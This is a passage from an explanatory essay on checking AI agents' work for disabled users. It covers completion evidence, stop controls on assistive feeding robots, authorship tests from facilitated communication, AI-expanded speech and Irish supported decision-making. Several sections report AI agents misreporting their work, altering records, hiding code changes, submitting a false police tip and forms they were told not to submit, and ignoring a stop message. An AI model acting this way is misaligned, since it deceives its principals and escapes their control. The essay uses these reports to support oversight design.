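| The bank's record | The shop charged or reserved this amount, once or more than once | What the money paid for |
| A saved file, closed and reopened | The file exists and contains this text | Whether the layout looks right and the text is correct |
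| A test of a stored value | The value meets the condition tested | Anything the test doesn't cover |

The records are most useful together. If an email arrives but no charge appears, the shop may take payment on delivery. If there is a charge but no email, the payment may have gone through but the order failed. A missing email is weak evidence by itself, since it may be late or in the spam folder.

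The last two kinds of evidence suit work on the principal's own computer. In the OLLA trial, looking for the PDF would have shown at once that it was missing. A test can be more exact. If the agent was asked to turn every mark below 50 red, a short program can check all 100 rows and list any cell with the wrong colour. But if the agent misunderstood the request and also wrote the test, the work and the test may both use 40 as the pass mark, and the test will succeed despite the error. Someone else should write the test, or the agent should tell the principal in plain words what the test checks.

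How the evidence reaches the principal matters as much as where it comes from. If an agent with access to the shopper's email summarises the shop's confirmation for her, she is still relying on the agent. She should be able to open the email itself in her usual mail program, and the agent can help by telling her who sent it and when.

None of these records can show that the result is what the person wanted. If the person wanted oat milk and the agent ordered cow's milk, the email will list cow's milk, the bank will show the correct price for it, and a test for one litre of milk will pass. A verifier that compares the order with the request will catch the mistake if the request mentioned oat milk. It won't catch a choice the request left open and the agent didn't report, such as which flavour of water to buy.

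Verifiers also have to guess which parts of a request are flexible. Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site will usually accept another. That is reasonable for many people, but a blind person may have named the site because it works with her screen reader and she will need to use that site to change the booking.

The read-back therefore has to point out what the request left open. Suppose the shopper had been less precise about her order. The agent could present this:

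> You asked for "oat milk, a sliced loaf and sparkling water by Thursday evening". Greenway's email lists one carton of oat milk, one sliced white loaf and six bottles of lemon sparkling water, arriving on Thursday between 6 and 7 pm. I chose white bread and lemon, which you didn't mention. You can change both for free until 10 pm on Wednesday. [Open the shop's email] [Change something]

The agent should have asked about the bread and the flavour while it was shopping. If it didn't, this message gives the shopper another chance to choose, and the first button lets her check the agent's account of the email.

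### How often agents misreport their own work

Developers' 2026 measurements of misreporting differ widely, partly because they count different things. OpenAI measured a 4.2% rate of misleading claims by GPT-6 Astra about what it could do. Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs (one in 500,000), according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings.

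The second figure is reassuring about deliberate deception, but the shopper can't use it to work out how many completion reports are wrong. One task may involve hundreds of outputs, only one of which is the final report. If an agent misreads the screen and reports an unsaved file as saved, that mistake probably wouldn't count as clearly dishonest, but it would mislead someone who can't see the file just as much as a lie would.

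*Empty Commitments* (2026) measures how often agents promise or claim actions they can't deliver, which is closer to what she needs to know. In a basic setup, at least 31.5% of the tested models' replies failed in this way, and the best model's rate was at least 24.3%. On requests collected from people's use of voice assistants, the rate was at least 18%. These are cautious minimums, calculated after two people labelled 400 replies by hand to test the automatic checker. They apply to the requests tested and aren't a general error rate for shopping agents.

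Agents can also interfere with the evidence. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes 2026 case studies in which agents altered records and hid a change to a program's code. Anthropic built these scenarios to study such behaviour, and they don't show how common it is. Still, this possibility makes a file that the agent can rewrite a weaker check than a bank record that it can only read. Even the shop's email is a weaker check if the agent has full access to the principal's mailbox. A developer could reduce this risk by letting the agent read and file messages but not edit or permanently delete them.

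A record that the agent can't change helps only if somebody looks at it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been using the model internally to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

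The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. In a separate case, Anthropic's model submitted forms on a government website although it was supposed to stop before submitting them.

The police website had stored an accurate record of the tip from the start, but no one had asked for the tip, so no one was waiting to find out what had happened to it. A shopper will notice by Friday if her groceries haven't come, but nothing similar will alert her to a form the agent sent by mistake. To catch actions like these, the agent's software should record every submission in a log the agent doesn't control and notify the principal straight away, even if the agent has reported nothing.

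## Assistive robots and agents for people who cannot step in by hand

The man who controls his computer with his eyes can see the agent add cow's milk to the basket, but it may pay before he can stop it. Engineers who build feeding robots know this problem well, because someone who can't push a fork away from their face needs another way to stop the robot. Their studies record how long people take to respond to these robots and what happens when a stop button fails.

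### What one answer costs

People who can't use their hands operate computers and robots by gaze, speech, a switch, a joystick held in the mouth, or sensors that pick up muscle or brain activity. Most of these inputs carry far less information per second than a hand on a mouse. Muscle and brain signals are also noisy and vary a lot even in the same person, according to Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*.

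Gaze is quick, but the dwell time needed to select an option delays every answer, and the computer can misinterpret even a long look. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) cites an interview in which a participant was looking at the interviewer but attending to a bottle behind them. Tiredness and drooping eyelids also make eye trackers less accurate, so an agent that asks many questions may misread more of the answers as the day goes on.

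Fischer-Janzen and colleagues surveyed people with severe motor disabilities, their families and medical professionals about a gaze-controlled arm, but they had people without motor impairments use the real robot to find workable dwell times. Those times may be too short for the people who need the arm, since the paper cites evidence that disabled and non-disabled people experience such controls differently.

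*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, reports how long six people with motor impairments took to choose each piece of food by selecting a point in a picture on their own phone or tablet. This typically took 6 seconds or less by touch or stylus, 10 seconds with a mouth joystick and 22 seconds by voice. Voice was slowest because the man using it had to zoom in through a grid. He could probably have answered a yes-or-no question faster, since voice control works better with buttons.

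Answering can also take physical effort. One woman had to pull herself sideways on her wheelchair's armrest to reach the top of her phone with a stylus. If an agent put its Approve button there, she would have to do this for every confirmation.

### One bite, step by step

The robot is an arm with a camera and a fork, attached to a wheelchair, a hospital table or a tripod. The user controls it through a web app, using whatever assistive device they already have. A bite goes like this:

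1. **Choosing.** The arm holds the camera above the plate. The user selects a piece of food in the picture, the software suggests up to three outlines, and the user picks one.
2. **Acquiring.** The arm skewers the food and moves to a resting position. The user sends it on, or back to the plate if the fork is empty.
3. **Approaching.** The arm moves to a point from which the camera can find the user's face.
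4. **Waiting.** It stays there until the user tells it to continue.
5. **Transferring.** The fork travels in a straight line and stops near the mouth. The user takes the bite, then sends the arm away.

The user can also pause the arm whenever it is moving, then resume, retry or go back. In a later home study, the user could take over completely and steer the arm himself.

A typical bite took between 1 minute and 2 minutes 26 seconds, depending on the person, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The man who used voice control was the slowest. He had to finish chewing and wait for a gap in the conversation before he could tell the arm to move away. The man who used a mouth joystick couldn't operate it while chewing either, because he had to suck on it to click, and he might have choked.

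A person's only input method may therefore be unavailable when they need it. Someone who controls a computer by voice would have the same trouble stopping an agent while on a phone call.

### When the stop button fails

The arm has several safeguards besides the pause button. It stops if it meets more than one newton of force, about the weight of a small apple, on its way to the face. The user also has an emergency stop button within reach. A separate program, called a watchdog, checks the sensors and the button 60 times a second. The arm stops if it receives no all-clear for half a second, so a lost connection stops it without any action from the user.

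During one meal, the arm made an unexpectedly large swing above the plate. A researcher pressed the emergency button, but the press didn't register, so a second researcher shut down the control software. During another meal, the arm made a similar swing but stopped at once when the user pressed the button.

The team then replaced the button's worn adapter and programmed the arm to reject plans with large swings. At a later meal, the only route the software could find in time involved a large swing, so the arm did not move until a researcher raised the limit.

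Someone eating alone has no second researcher to stop the robot arm, so they need a second way to stop it themselves, and a sound or light that confirms the first press of the stop button worked. They should also test the button before each meal, because a watchdog can detect that the button is connected and still miss a press.

Stopping is harder to guarantee when a person and a machine steer together, an arrangement known as shared control. Farhadi and colleagues give a common formula for combining their commands:

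u_final = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_AI

Here u_human is the person's command, u_AI is the machine's, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. Many systems raise α when the machine's estimate of what the person wants is more certain.

Suppose α is 0.75 and the machine commands the arm to move right at 4 centimetres per second. If the user does nothing, the arm moves right at 3 centimetres per second. If he steers left at 4, it still moves right at 2. When the machine has high confidence in the wrong movement, the user can steer against it as hard as his controls allow and still not stop the arm, so a stop command has to bypass the formula.

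### Meals at home

One of the six people, a man with quadriplegia who had helped develop the robot, then used it at home for five days. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested another feeding robot in the homes of two people who had also helped design it.

| Study | Meals | Food picked up | Food delivered to the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanavati and colleagues, six people on campus | 6 | 75% of attempts | 94% for one person, 100% for the others |
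| Nanavati and colleagues, one person at home | 10 | At least 80% in 5 meals | At least 80% in 6 meals |
| Jenamani and colleagues, two people at home | 6 | 89% on average | 93% on average |

The home results in the second row count only what the robot did by itself. When it failed, the man often steered it. Poor lighting sometimes made the robot misjudge where his face was, and he didn't want it "nearing my eyes". Steering the fork to his mouth took many commands, so he adjusted the arm's resting position until he could bring the fork there by rotating one joint, which took only one button press.

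In the six campus meals, users solved 47 problems themselves and researchers stepped in 24 times. Almost half of the 47 occurred in one meal, mostly because browser windows kept covering the robot's controls. In the FEAST meals, researchers stepped in 18 times, 11 of them because of a damaged marker on a mug handle or a recurring network fault. Many of the problems had little to do with moving food, but a person who can't reach the equipment still needs help with them.

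These studies are small, and people who helped build a robot probably find it easier to use than others would. Relatively few assistive robot arms have gone into homes for repeated use, according to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026).

### Silence as an answer

FEAST lets the robot act on silence when picking up food, but not when bringing it to the user's face. If the user presses nothing for ten seconds after the robot suggests a piece of food, the robot picks it up. Before moving the fork to the user's face, the robot asks for confirmation, and then it waits for the user to open their mouth. Picking up food without an answer makes sense because a wrong piece on the fork does no harm.

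A countdown can save the user a lot of effort. If someone would approve nine suggestions out of ten, a robot that asks every time needs ten answers, while one that goes ahead after a countdown needs only one refusal. But the user has to refuse before time runs out. One FEAST user set a countdown to 100 seconds for a meal with company and still found it too short. "I kept watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation," they said.

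Nanavati and colleagues' robot waits for an answer unless the user turns on an auto-continue setting. Waiting can be awkward. One man talked for about two minutes with the robot's arm in front of his face before he remembered to send it away, though this did no harm.

Auto-continue caused a more worrying mistake when the man with voice control pressed "back" by accident. The arm withdrew from his mouth, then returned when the camera found his face. The team later fixed this. An agent could make the same mistake if its user cancelled a payment and a countdown then restarted it. Cancelling an action should also cancel any timer that could repeat it.

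### Robots that respond to chewing and facial expressions

Some robots are now designed to work without commands. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit control" for a robot that acts by itself but adjusts to a person's natural behaviour, and examines two feeding systems.

The first, *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), is built to judge when someone is ready for the next bite. The user wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which pick up head movements, chewing and speech. A model uses these signals to estimate how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot arm moves towards the mouth if the estimate is at or below a threshold the user has chosen, and otherwise it stops. If the estimate is five seconds, for example, the arm moves when the threshold is six and stops when it is four. When the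 user starts talking, the estimate should rise and the arm should wait.

Fifteen people without motor impairments compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths and one that offered food at fixed intervals. Most of them preferred WAFFLE. Two people with motor impairments also tried it at home.

The second system, CRAFTT, monitors the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Twenty-six people without motor impairments tried it.

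The argument for implicit control is that it spares people a decision at every bite. One of the two WAFFLE users with impairments said they could "have a conversation and eat at the same time". Gupta and colleagues also found that people often felt in control without giving commands. People described this feeling in 11 of the 15 comments on WAFFLE's responsiveness and 13 of the 15 on CRAFTT's.

People can feel in control of a machine that they can't stop. One CRAFTT user said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." But as Gupta and colleagues describe it, CRAFTT responds to reactions by changing the fork's speed and final distance. The fork still arrives when it slows down, and a user who mistakes slowing for stopping may not discover the error until they urgently need the fork to stop.

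The sensors also make mistakes. WAFFLE sometimes failed to detect that a person was still chewing, so that person had to monitor it. Some people felt they had to sit unnaturally still, and a few preferred opening their mouths because it was a clear signal. Only two of the 43 people in the two studies had motor impairments. WAFFLE's model was trained on data from 14 people without motor impairments, so it may misread someone with involuntary movements or weak facial muscles.

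Gupta and colleagues mention that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override. The override should be required for anything that could hurt the user. It also makes sense to let natural signals pause a machine more easily than they start it, because a mistaken pause wastes a few seconds, while a mistaken start can bring a fork to someone's lips while they are talking. A computer-use agent could likewise slow down when its user's gaze lingers on an item in the basket, but it shouldn't treat a look at the Pay button as approval.

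### Six seconds to stop an agent

The robot studies didn't test computer-use agents, so what follows extrapolates from their findings. Software can act much faster than a robot arm, which makes it harder to stop. However, software can often return to an earlier state, while a robot arm can't undo an injury.

Suppose the agent acts every two seconds, and the man who controls his computer with his eyes needs six seconds to find the stop button and hold his gaze on it.

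| Time | What the agent does | What the man does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Adds cow's milk | Sees the mistake |
| 2 seconds | Opens the basket | Looks for the stop button |
| 4 seconds | Opens the checkout | Holds his gaze on the button |
| 6 seconds | Presses Pay | Completes the stop, just too late |

If he notices a mistake immediately, the agent takes three more actions before he stops it. If he needs three seconds to notice, it takes four more actions. In general, the number is (r + s) / T, rounded down, where r is the time he takes to notice, s is the time he takes to stop the agent, and T is the time between actions.

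To give him time to stop it, the agent only needs to slow down before an action that is hard to undo. A single ten-second gap would lengthen a twelve-step order from 24 seconds to 32. Leaving ten seconds between all actions would also let him stop the agent before its next one, but the order would take two minutes. One person whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted a feeding robot to move as fast as possible until the last moments before it reached their head.

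A gap before acting suits actions the man has already told the agent to take without asking, such as sending routine email replies. The agent could hold each reply for ten seconds, during which one selection cancels it. The gap doesn't replace confirmation. Payments still need a yes, because he may be asleep or his eye tracker may have lost its calibration.

The right gap depends on the user. During setup, the agent's software could ask the user to press stop a few times when a mark appears on the screen, then base the gap on the slowest attempt. It should repeat the test when the user is tired or changes equipment.

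Because of the delay, an undo button should also be able to reverse several actions at once. If three harmless actions follow the mistake, he has four to undo. Undoing them one at a time takes 24 seconds, at six seconds each, whereas a button labelled "Go back to before the milk" takes six. The agent has to save the state of the task often enough to make that possible.

The stop control needs to work while the agent is busy. If the agent and the eye tracker control the same pointer, the agent may move it away just as the man reaches the button. A pop-up may also cover the button, as happened with the feeding robot's controls. A physical switch that he can press with his cheek or foot avoids both problems, if he has enough movement to use one. The switch should stop the software that carries out the agent's clicks instead of sending the model a message, because the model may not act on the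 message, as happened to the woman whose agent deleted her email.

The same software can act as a watchdog that blocks the agent's irreversible actions while the eye tracker is disconnected, but it should let harmless work continue. The feeding robot's web app cancelled the arm's movement twice because a browser window had covered the app, and the user had to close the window and start the movement again.

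What the agent should do when he doesn't answer depends on what it was going to do next:

| Next step | If no answer comes |
|---|---|
| Add an item he named to the basket | Add it and list it for him |
| Choose between two flavours | Leave the choice open and continue with the other items |
| Pay, send a message or delete a file | Wait, keep the work so far, and show that the question is still open |
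| Pay before a delivery slot expires | Let the slot go, then offer the next one |

In the last row, he may miss the delivery he wanted. He can avoid this by authorising the purchase in advance, up to a price he chooses. In Jenamani and colleagues' interviews, one user of a feeding robot similarly wanted it to make more decisions by itself during social meals. Another said that pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen made them feel they had lost control.

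People should be able to state their preferences about a robot's behavior once, in ordinary language. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) examines ways to reduce the effort this takes, in a study of 10 adults with severe physical impairments and their preferences for a robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them.

Correcting a misunderstood preference can take more effort than the preference saves. One FEAST user asked to end each sip by pressing a button, and the language model applied the change to the fork and the face wipe as well. The robot reported what it had changed, so the user could see the mistake, but correcting it took several more messages. Typing those could take minutes for someone who types with their eyes. The agent should show the exact change before making it, with one button to accept it and another to restore the old setting.

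Stopping partway through a task can leave things in a bad state. A robot arm that freezes with a fork in someone's mouth still endangers them. FEAST's fork is therefore designed to snap at a weak point under too much force, leaving only the soft tip behind. An agent that stops halfway through replacing the names in a contract leaves a document with two sets of names. It should work on a copy, so that the original stays intact if the user stops it or never answers its question.

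## Assisted typing and AI-written speech: testing whose message it is

Some people who don't speak depend on a helper to produce their messages. In facilitated communication, the helper supports the person's hand, wrist or arm while the person points to letters. In newer variants, such as the rapid prompting method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds up a letter board and prompts the person with words or gestures. The messages can be fluent and moving. But if the helper is choosing the letters without realising it, the person can't say so, because any objection has to go through the same helper.

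An AI system that turns a few words or weak signals into a finished message could put its user in a milder version of this position. More than thirty years ago, researchers developed a test for human helpers, which developers can adapt for AI systems.

### Showing the two people different things

The test is called message passing, and it goes like this:

1. A researcher shows the person a picture, such as a cup.
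2. The facilitator sees the same picture, a different one or nothing, and doesn't know what the person saw.
3. The person types the name of the picture with the facilitator's support.
4. The researcher compares the answer with what each of them saw.

If the person saw a cup and the facilitator saw a train, typing "cup" shows that the word came from the person, and typing "train" shows that it came from the facilitator. When both saw the cup, the right answer doesn't show who wrote it. Everyday conversation has the same problem, because a parent or teacher usually knows roughly what the person might say.

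Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) ran the test with nine facilitators and 12 people at an institutional autism programme, who were chosen as its most competent users of the method. According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of the method, the facilitators firmly believed in it and told the participants that the study would show others the method was real. In 180 trials, the pairs gave no clearly correct answer about the participant's picture. When the two pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture.

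Training didn't help either. Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training, with facilitators who could neither see nor hear the questions. Nobody showed unexpected literacy in the tests, although some facilitators had reported new abilities during the training.

By then people were relying on such messages in court. In 1992 Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl, appeared through a facilitator to accuse her father and brother of sexual abuse. Her lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist, to test the method. The pair correctly identified only objects that the facilitator had seen, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

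### Eleven pupils in Finland

The most detailed results come from a later experiment, *Authorship in facilitated communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014), which tested all 11 pupils who used the method in two Finnish schools. The pupils had autism, Down syndrome or severe intellectual disabilities, and had used facilitated communication for one to three years. Because of what they typed, school staff believed that six of them had normal or even superior intelligence.

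| Task | What the facilitator saw | Right or partly right |
|---|---|---|
| Naming objects and copying words | The same as the pupil | 81 of 100 |
| Naming objects | Nothing | 1 of 49 |
| Naming pictures | A different picture | 0 of 34 |
| Describing pictures | One word related to the picture | 0 of 35 |
| Copying words | Different words | 2 of 72 |

When pupils had to copy a word and the facilitator had seen a different one, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 answers. In another task, the pupils saw a rabbit asleep in a cage and the facilitators saw only the word "sleeps". No pair mentioned a rabbit, and one typed "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night".

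The researcher also asked pupils to type their own names while the facilitators kept their eyes closed. None succeeded. She then quietly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two pupils turned it back over, but the others went on tapping the blank side as their facilitators guided them.

One pupil could write his name with a pen, but he typed "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were closed. Yet in a pilot session, when the researcher asked him why he didn't type with everyone, the typed reply included "I want to be sure that I will be understood right". If a facilitator is writing the pupil's messages, the facilitator can also write the answers to questions about them, so asking through the facilitator can't show whether the words are the pupil's own.

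None of this means facilitators are dishonest. Saloviita and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the messages to facilitators' small unconscious movements and reports that facilitators were surprised to learn the messages were their own.

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's *Facilitated Communication* sets out the association's 2018 position that therapists should not use the technique or treat its messages as the disabled person's own. In May 2026, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities readopted its *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, which lists eight organisations that do not support these methods and one that does.

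The case against letter boards is different because hardly anyone has tested them. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026) found no study that met its criteria. It started from 5,856 publications that mention the methods, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. AAIDD says that evidence for rapid prompting is lacking, whereas there is considerable evidence that the facilitator writes the messages in facilitated communication.

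### What supporters reply

Supporters argue that the test itself makes people fail, because a person who has been doubted all their life may become anxious when strangers demand proof, struggle to find an exact word on command, or be unable to start a movement at will. Saloviita and colleagues designed their study to address these objections. The school's own speech therapist ran the sessions in familiar rooms without screens, and she accepted approximate answers. Eight of ten pupils could point without help to all ten pictures she named, so a general inability to point doesn't explain the failures of those eight.

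The pattern of errors is even stronger evidence against these explanations. Anxiety should also have lowered accuracy on the tasks in which the facilitator knew the answer, but the pairs got 81% of those right. And trouble finding the word "rabbit" doesn't explain why the pair typed the facilitator's cue instead.

Other supporters rely on different kinds of evidence. The best-known study, *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), by the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, found that letter-board users tend to look at a letter before they point to it. This suggests that they are aiming and that nobody is simply pushing their hand. But if the helper gave a cue first, the eye movements don't show who picked the letter. The New York Times reporter watched Soma Mukhopadhyay, who created the rapid prompting method, occasionally tap under the board or lean towards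 a letter while a young woman spelled. Mukhopadhyay acknowledges that helpers can influence the output.

Studies of movement and writing style have a similar gap, because a person can contribute to a movement, or to how a text is worded, without deciding what the text says. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, used motion sensors in a single case, while *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* looked for personal style in facilitated writing. Torres (2026), in *Motoric signatures to detect original authorship versus cognitive effort*, recorded one autistic man who could already type by himself. She found that he moved differently when typing his own answer than when typing the same phrase on instruction. Torres is sympathetic to assisted typing but writes that there is still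 no objective way to track authorship in people who depend on it.

Supporters' strongest evidence is that some people went on to type alone. Mukhopadhyay's son Tito did, and ASHA's statement explicitly leaves out independent typing. But Mukhopadhyay told the newspaper that of the thousands of people she has trained, only about 15 came to write or type on a keyboard by themselves. That is under 1%, and their later independence doesn't show who wrote everyone else's messages.

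The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) objects that ASHA's statements presume, on incomplete evidence, that all such messages are someone else's words. This objection is stronger for letter boards than for typing with a supported hand. Silencing someone who can communicate would be a terrible mistake, but that is also a reason to test, because only a test could show that the messages are that person's own. Alexandra Woolgar, a Cambridge neuroscientist who worries about underestimating people, is now running blinded tests of assisted spelling. Jaswal and his co-authors don't want more message-passing studies.

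### When an aid turns four words into a promise

Most people who use communication aids don't need anyone to hold their hand or letter board. They type or select words by gaze, touch or switch, and the aid speaks them. The words are clearly theirs, but the method is slow, so some aids now use language models to expand abbreviations or a few keywords into full sentences. Google researchers reported in 2023 that two people with the motor neurone disease ALS, who typed by gaze, entered text 29% to 60% faster with one such system, SpeakFaster, than with their usual method.

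*Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes worries among users and practitioners that AI makes people's messages sound alike and blurs the line between the user's voice and the system's. But it also cites a study in which users gave up some control to deliver a humorous comment faster. That trade makes sense for a joke, which depends on timing, but less so for a promise.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the man who types with his eyes gets a message from his sister: "Does Saturday work for Mum's party? Should we have a cake?" He types "sat ok cake yes", and his aid suggests:

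> Saturday works for me, and I'll bring the cake!

| Part of the message | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Saturday works | "sat ok" |
| There should be a cake | "cake yes" |
| He will bring it | The model |
| The cheerful tone | The model |

He only agreed that there should be a cake, although the sentence is fluent and fits the conversation, and people often offer to bring something when they answer such a message. If the aid speaks or sends the sentence at once, his sister will stop looking for a cake. If he also has a shopping agent that reads his messages, it might order one, because words that appear to be his suggest that he wanted it.

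He can read the suggestion, so he is much better off than the Finnish pupils. Still, correcting it might take him a minute of typing while his sister waits, and he may decide that it's easier to buy a cake. The aid should make the accurate version the easiest one to choose:

> 1. Saturday works for me. Yes, let's have a cake.
>
> 2. Saturday works for me. Yes, and I'll bring the cake. (This adds an offer from you.)
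>
> 3. Send exactly what I typed.

A general instruction to "stay close to the user's meaning" probably won't be enough, since the model may infer that he meant the offer. It is easier to check each suggestion for additions to the typed words, such as promises, prices, dates, consent or apologies. The aid can let the model improve grammar freely but require the user to choose any of these additions separately.

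### Brain signals and likely words

A speech brain-computer interface leaves more for the model to fill in. Electrodes record activity while a person tries to speak, and a decoder estimates which sounds the person is attempting. Those estimates are uncertain, so a language model helps to pick words that both fit the signal and make a plausible sentence. In simplified form:

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

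The first factor on the right is how well the words fit the brain signal. The second is the probability the language model assigns to the words without using the signal.

Decoding attempted speech can work very well. In 2023 Willett and colleagues did it for a woman with ALS at 62 words per minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 Card and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy with another person with ALS, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Even at that accuracy, one word in 40 is wrong, and which word it is matters a great deal.

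Suppose a friend invites a user out and he tries to say "I can't come on Friday". The signal fits "can't" somewhat better than "can", by 60 to 40. But the language model has his past messages, in which he usually accepts, and rates "I can come" as four times as likely as "I can't come". The result is:

| | Fit with the signal | Language model | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can come" | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 73% |
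| "I can't come" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 27% |

The interface then produces a clear, confident sentence saying that he can come, even though his brain signal indicated that he can't. The model gave more weight to its guess about what he usually says than to the signal. Facilitators may do something similar when they expect a particular word.

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) proposes matching the amount of help to the situation. If the signal is clear and little is at stake, the system should complete words quickly. If the signal is less certain, it should offer alternatives or ask for a light confirmation. If a mistake would be serious, it should ask explicitly or decline to guess. For the Friday message, the system should show both versions on the screen, because the evidence is weak and the two sentences mean opposite things.

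The proposal is a framework and includes no data from users. It also warns about systems that learn from what people accept. If a user accepts a wrong sentence because he is tired, the system may count his quick acceptance as a success and suggest more sentences like it.

Nagarajan suggests separating the model's contribution from the decoder's by holding the decoded brain signal constant and changing only the assistance, comparing no completion, completion, and completion that takes uncertainty into account. A researcher could add a message-passing test by showing the user a card that says "refuse the invitation" and hiding it from the model, while giving the model a history of accepted invitations. If refusals regularly come out as acceptances, the model is writing the answers. The same test would work for the aid that offered to bring a cake.

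### When a yes counts

These experiments suggest that when an agent asks before it pays or sends something, the confirmation counts only if the principal could have answered differently and the agent could not have supplied the answer.

The first half fails if "no" is missing, hard to reach or much slower than "yes", or if the agent treats silence as agreement. The second half fails if the agent can click the shop's Confirm button itself, or if a language model interprets the user's reply. If a user types "cake later", a model might expand this into "Yes, order the cake for later" and pass it to the agent as consent the user never gave. For payments, the user's yes should therefore go from the switch, key or gaze button to the software that controls the purchase without passing through a model.

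Simple arithmetic shows why the ability to say no matters so much. Suppose 80% of an agent's proposals are what the user wants, and she says yes to 95% of those.

| How often she says yes to a proposal she doesn't want | Chance that she wants it, given her yes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 5% | 99% |

In the first row, her yes adds almost nothing to what the agent already assumed. A long record of approvals can't show which row applies, because it would look good in all of them. The developer has to find out how she responds when the right answer is no. During setup, the agent could ask her to choose between two pictured drinks without revealing her choice, and then propose each drink in turn. If she accepts both, the agent needs a better way of asking before it handles her money.

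Asking for something the agent doesn't know also helps. "Which day do you want the delivery?" is a better check than "Thursday, as usual?" because the user can't answer it by simply agreeing. Open questions may be too hard for the woman with dementia, though. The agent could show her pictures of oranges and apples, then ask again later with the pictures swapped. If she picks the picture on the left both times, the agent still doesn't know which fruit she wants. These checks take effort, especially for someone with a slow input device, so they make sense only for choices that matter.

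A user may also refuse physically. Four of the Finnish pupils sometimes resisted facilitation by force, or by spitting and kicking. Whatever the pupils meant by it, an agent's designers should not let a typed "yes" override a user who pushes the tablet away.

### Where software differs from a human helper

The comparison with facilitated communication is unfair to AI aids in one important way, because the user's own words can be separated from what the model adds. The gaze typist enters his four words before the model adds anything, and he can still communicate with the model switched off, so only the additions are in doubt. When a helper supports the typist's hand, researchers can't remove the helper's contribution from the message, and many of the people tested produced nothing readable on their own.

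Software is also easier to test than a facilitator, who can't forget the picture after seeing it. A developer can remove a fact from a model's input and rerun the same recorded keystrokes as often as needed, without putting the user through a stressful session. The aid can also store what the user typed next to what it said for him, so that he or someone he trusts can compare them later. But software isn't accountable in the way a person is. Human supporters can have legal duties to the people they help, as they do in Ireland, and a facilitator who learns the test results can decide to stop. A faulty model repeats its mistake for every user until its developer notices.

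An agent may also have far more information about its user than a classroom assistant does. In the Finnish pilot, all the pupils who typed with support gave their mothers' names correctly, but none could give their own birthday, perhaps because the facilitators didn't know it. An agent with access to someone's email and calendar can find both, as well as what the person usually has for lunch, and could answer questions about them convincingly without any input from the person. A test of authorship therefore has to use information the agent doesn't have, such as a picture on a card that its camera can't see.

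## Supported decision-making under Irish law

Suppose the woman with dementia chooses oranges from two pictures, and again after the agent swaps the pictures. The choice is clearly hers, but her son may think she shouldn't buy fruit she forgets to eat, or that someone with her diagnosis shouldn't be deciding at all. Irish law has had detailed rules for such situations since 2023. They apply to human helpers, but an agent's developer can borrow much from them.

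### From best interests to will and preferences

Under substitute decision-making, a court finds that someone can't manage their affairs and appoints another person, often called a guardian, to decide for them. The guardian usually considers the person's best interests. Jenny Hatch, an American with Down syndrome, lived under guardianship in Virginia. She says she had to live in a group home and that her phone and laptop were taken away. In 2013 she won the right to make her own decisions with support, and moved in with friends.

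Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a contract. States must provide the support people need to use it, with safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence.

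The National Disability Authority's *Realising Article 12 UNCRPD in Ireland* says it was clear from the start that Article 12 needed clarifying. The UN committee that monitors the convention clarified it in General Comment No. 1 (2014), which calls on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. Under the comment, if nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant effort, the people around them should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

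The two standards can lead to different orders. If the woman with dementia could no longer answer questions about food, a helper following her best interests might order low-salt soup. A helper following the best interpretation of her wishes might order bacon, because she bought it every Saturday for forty years and still smiles at the smell. An agent's long record of her orders is useful evidence of her wishes, but it shows only what she bought, and the bacon may have been for her husband.

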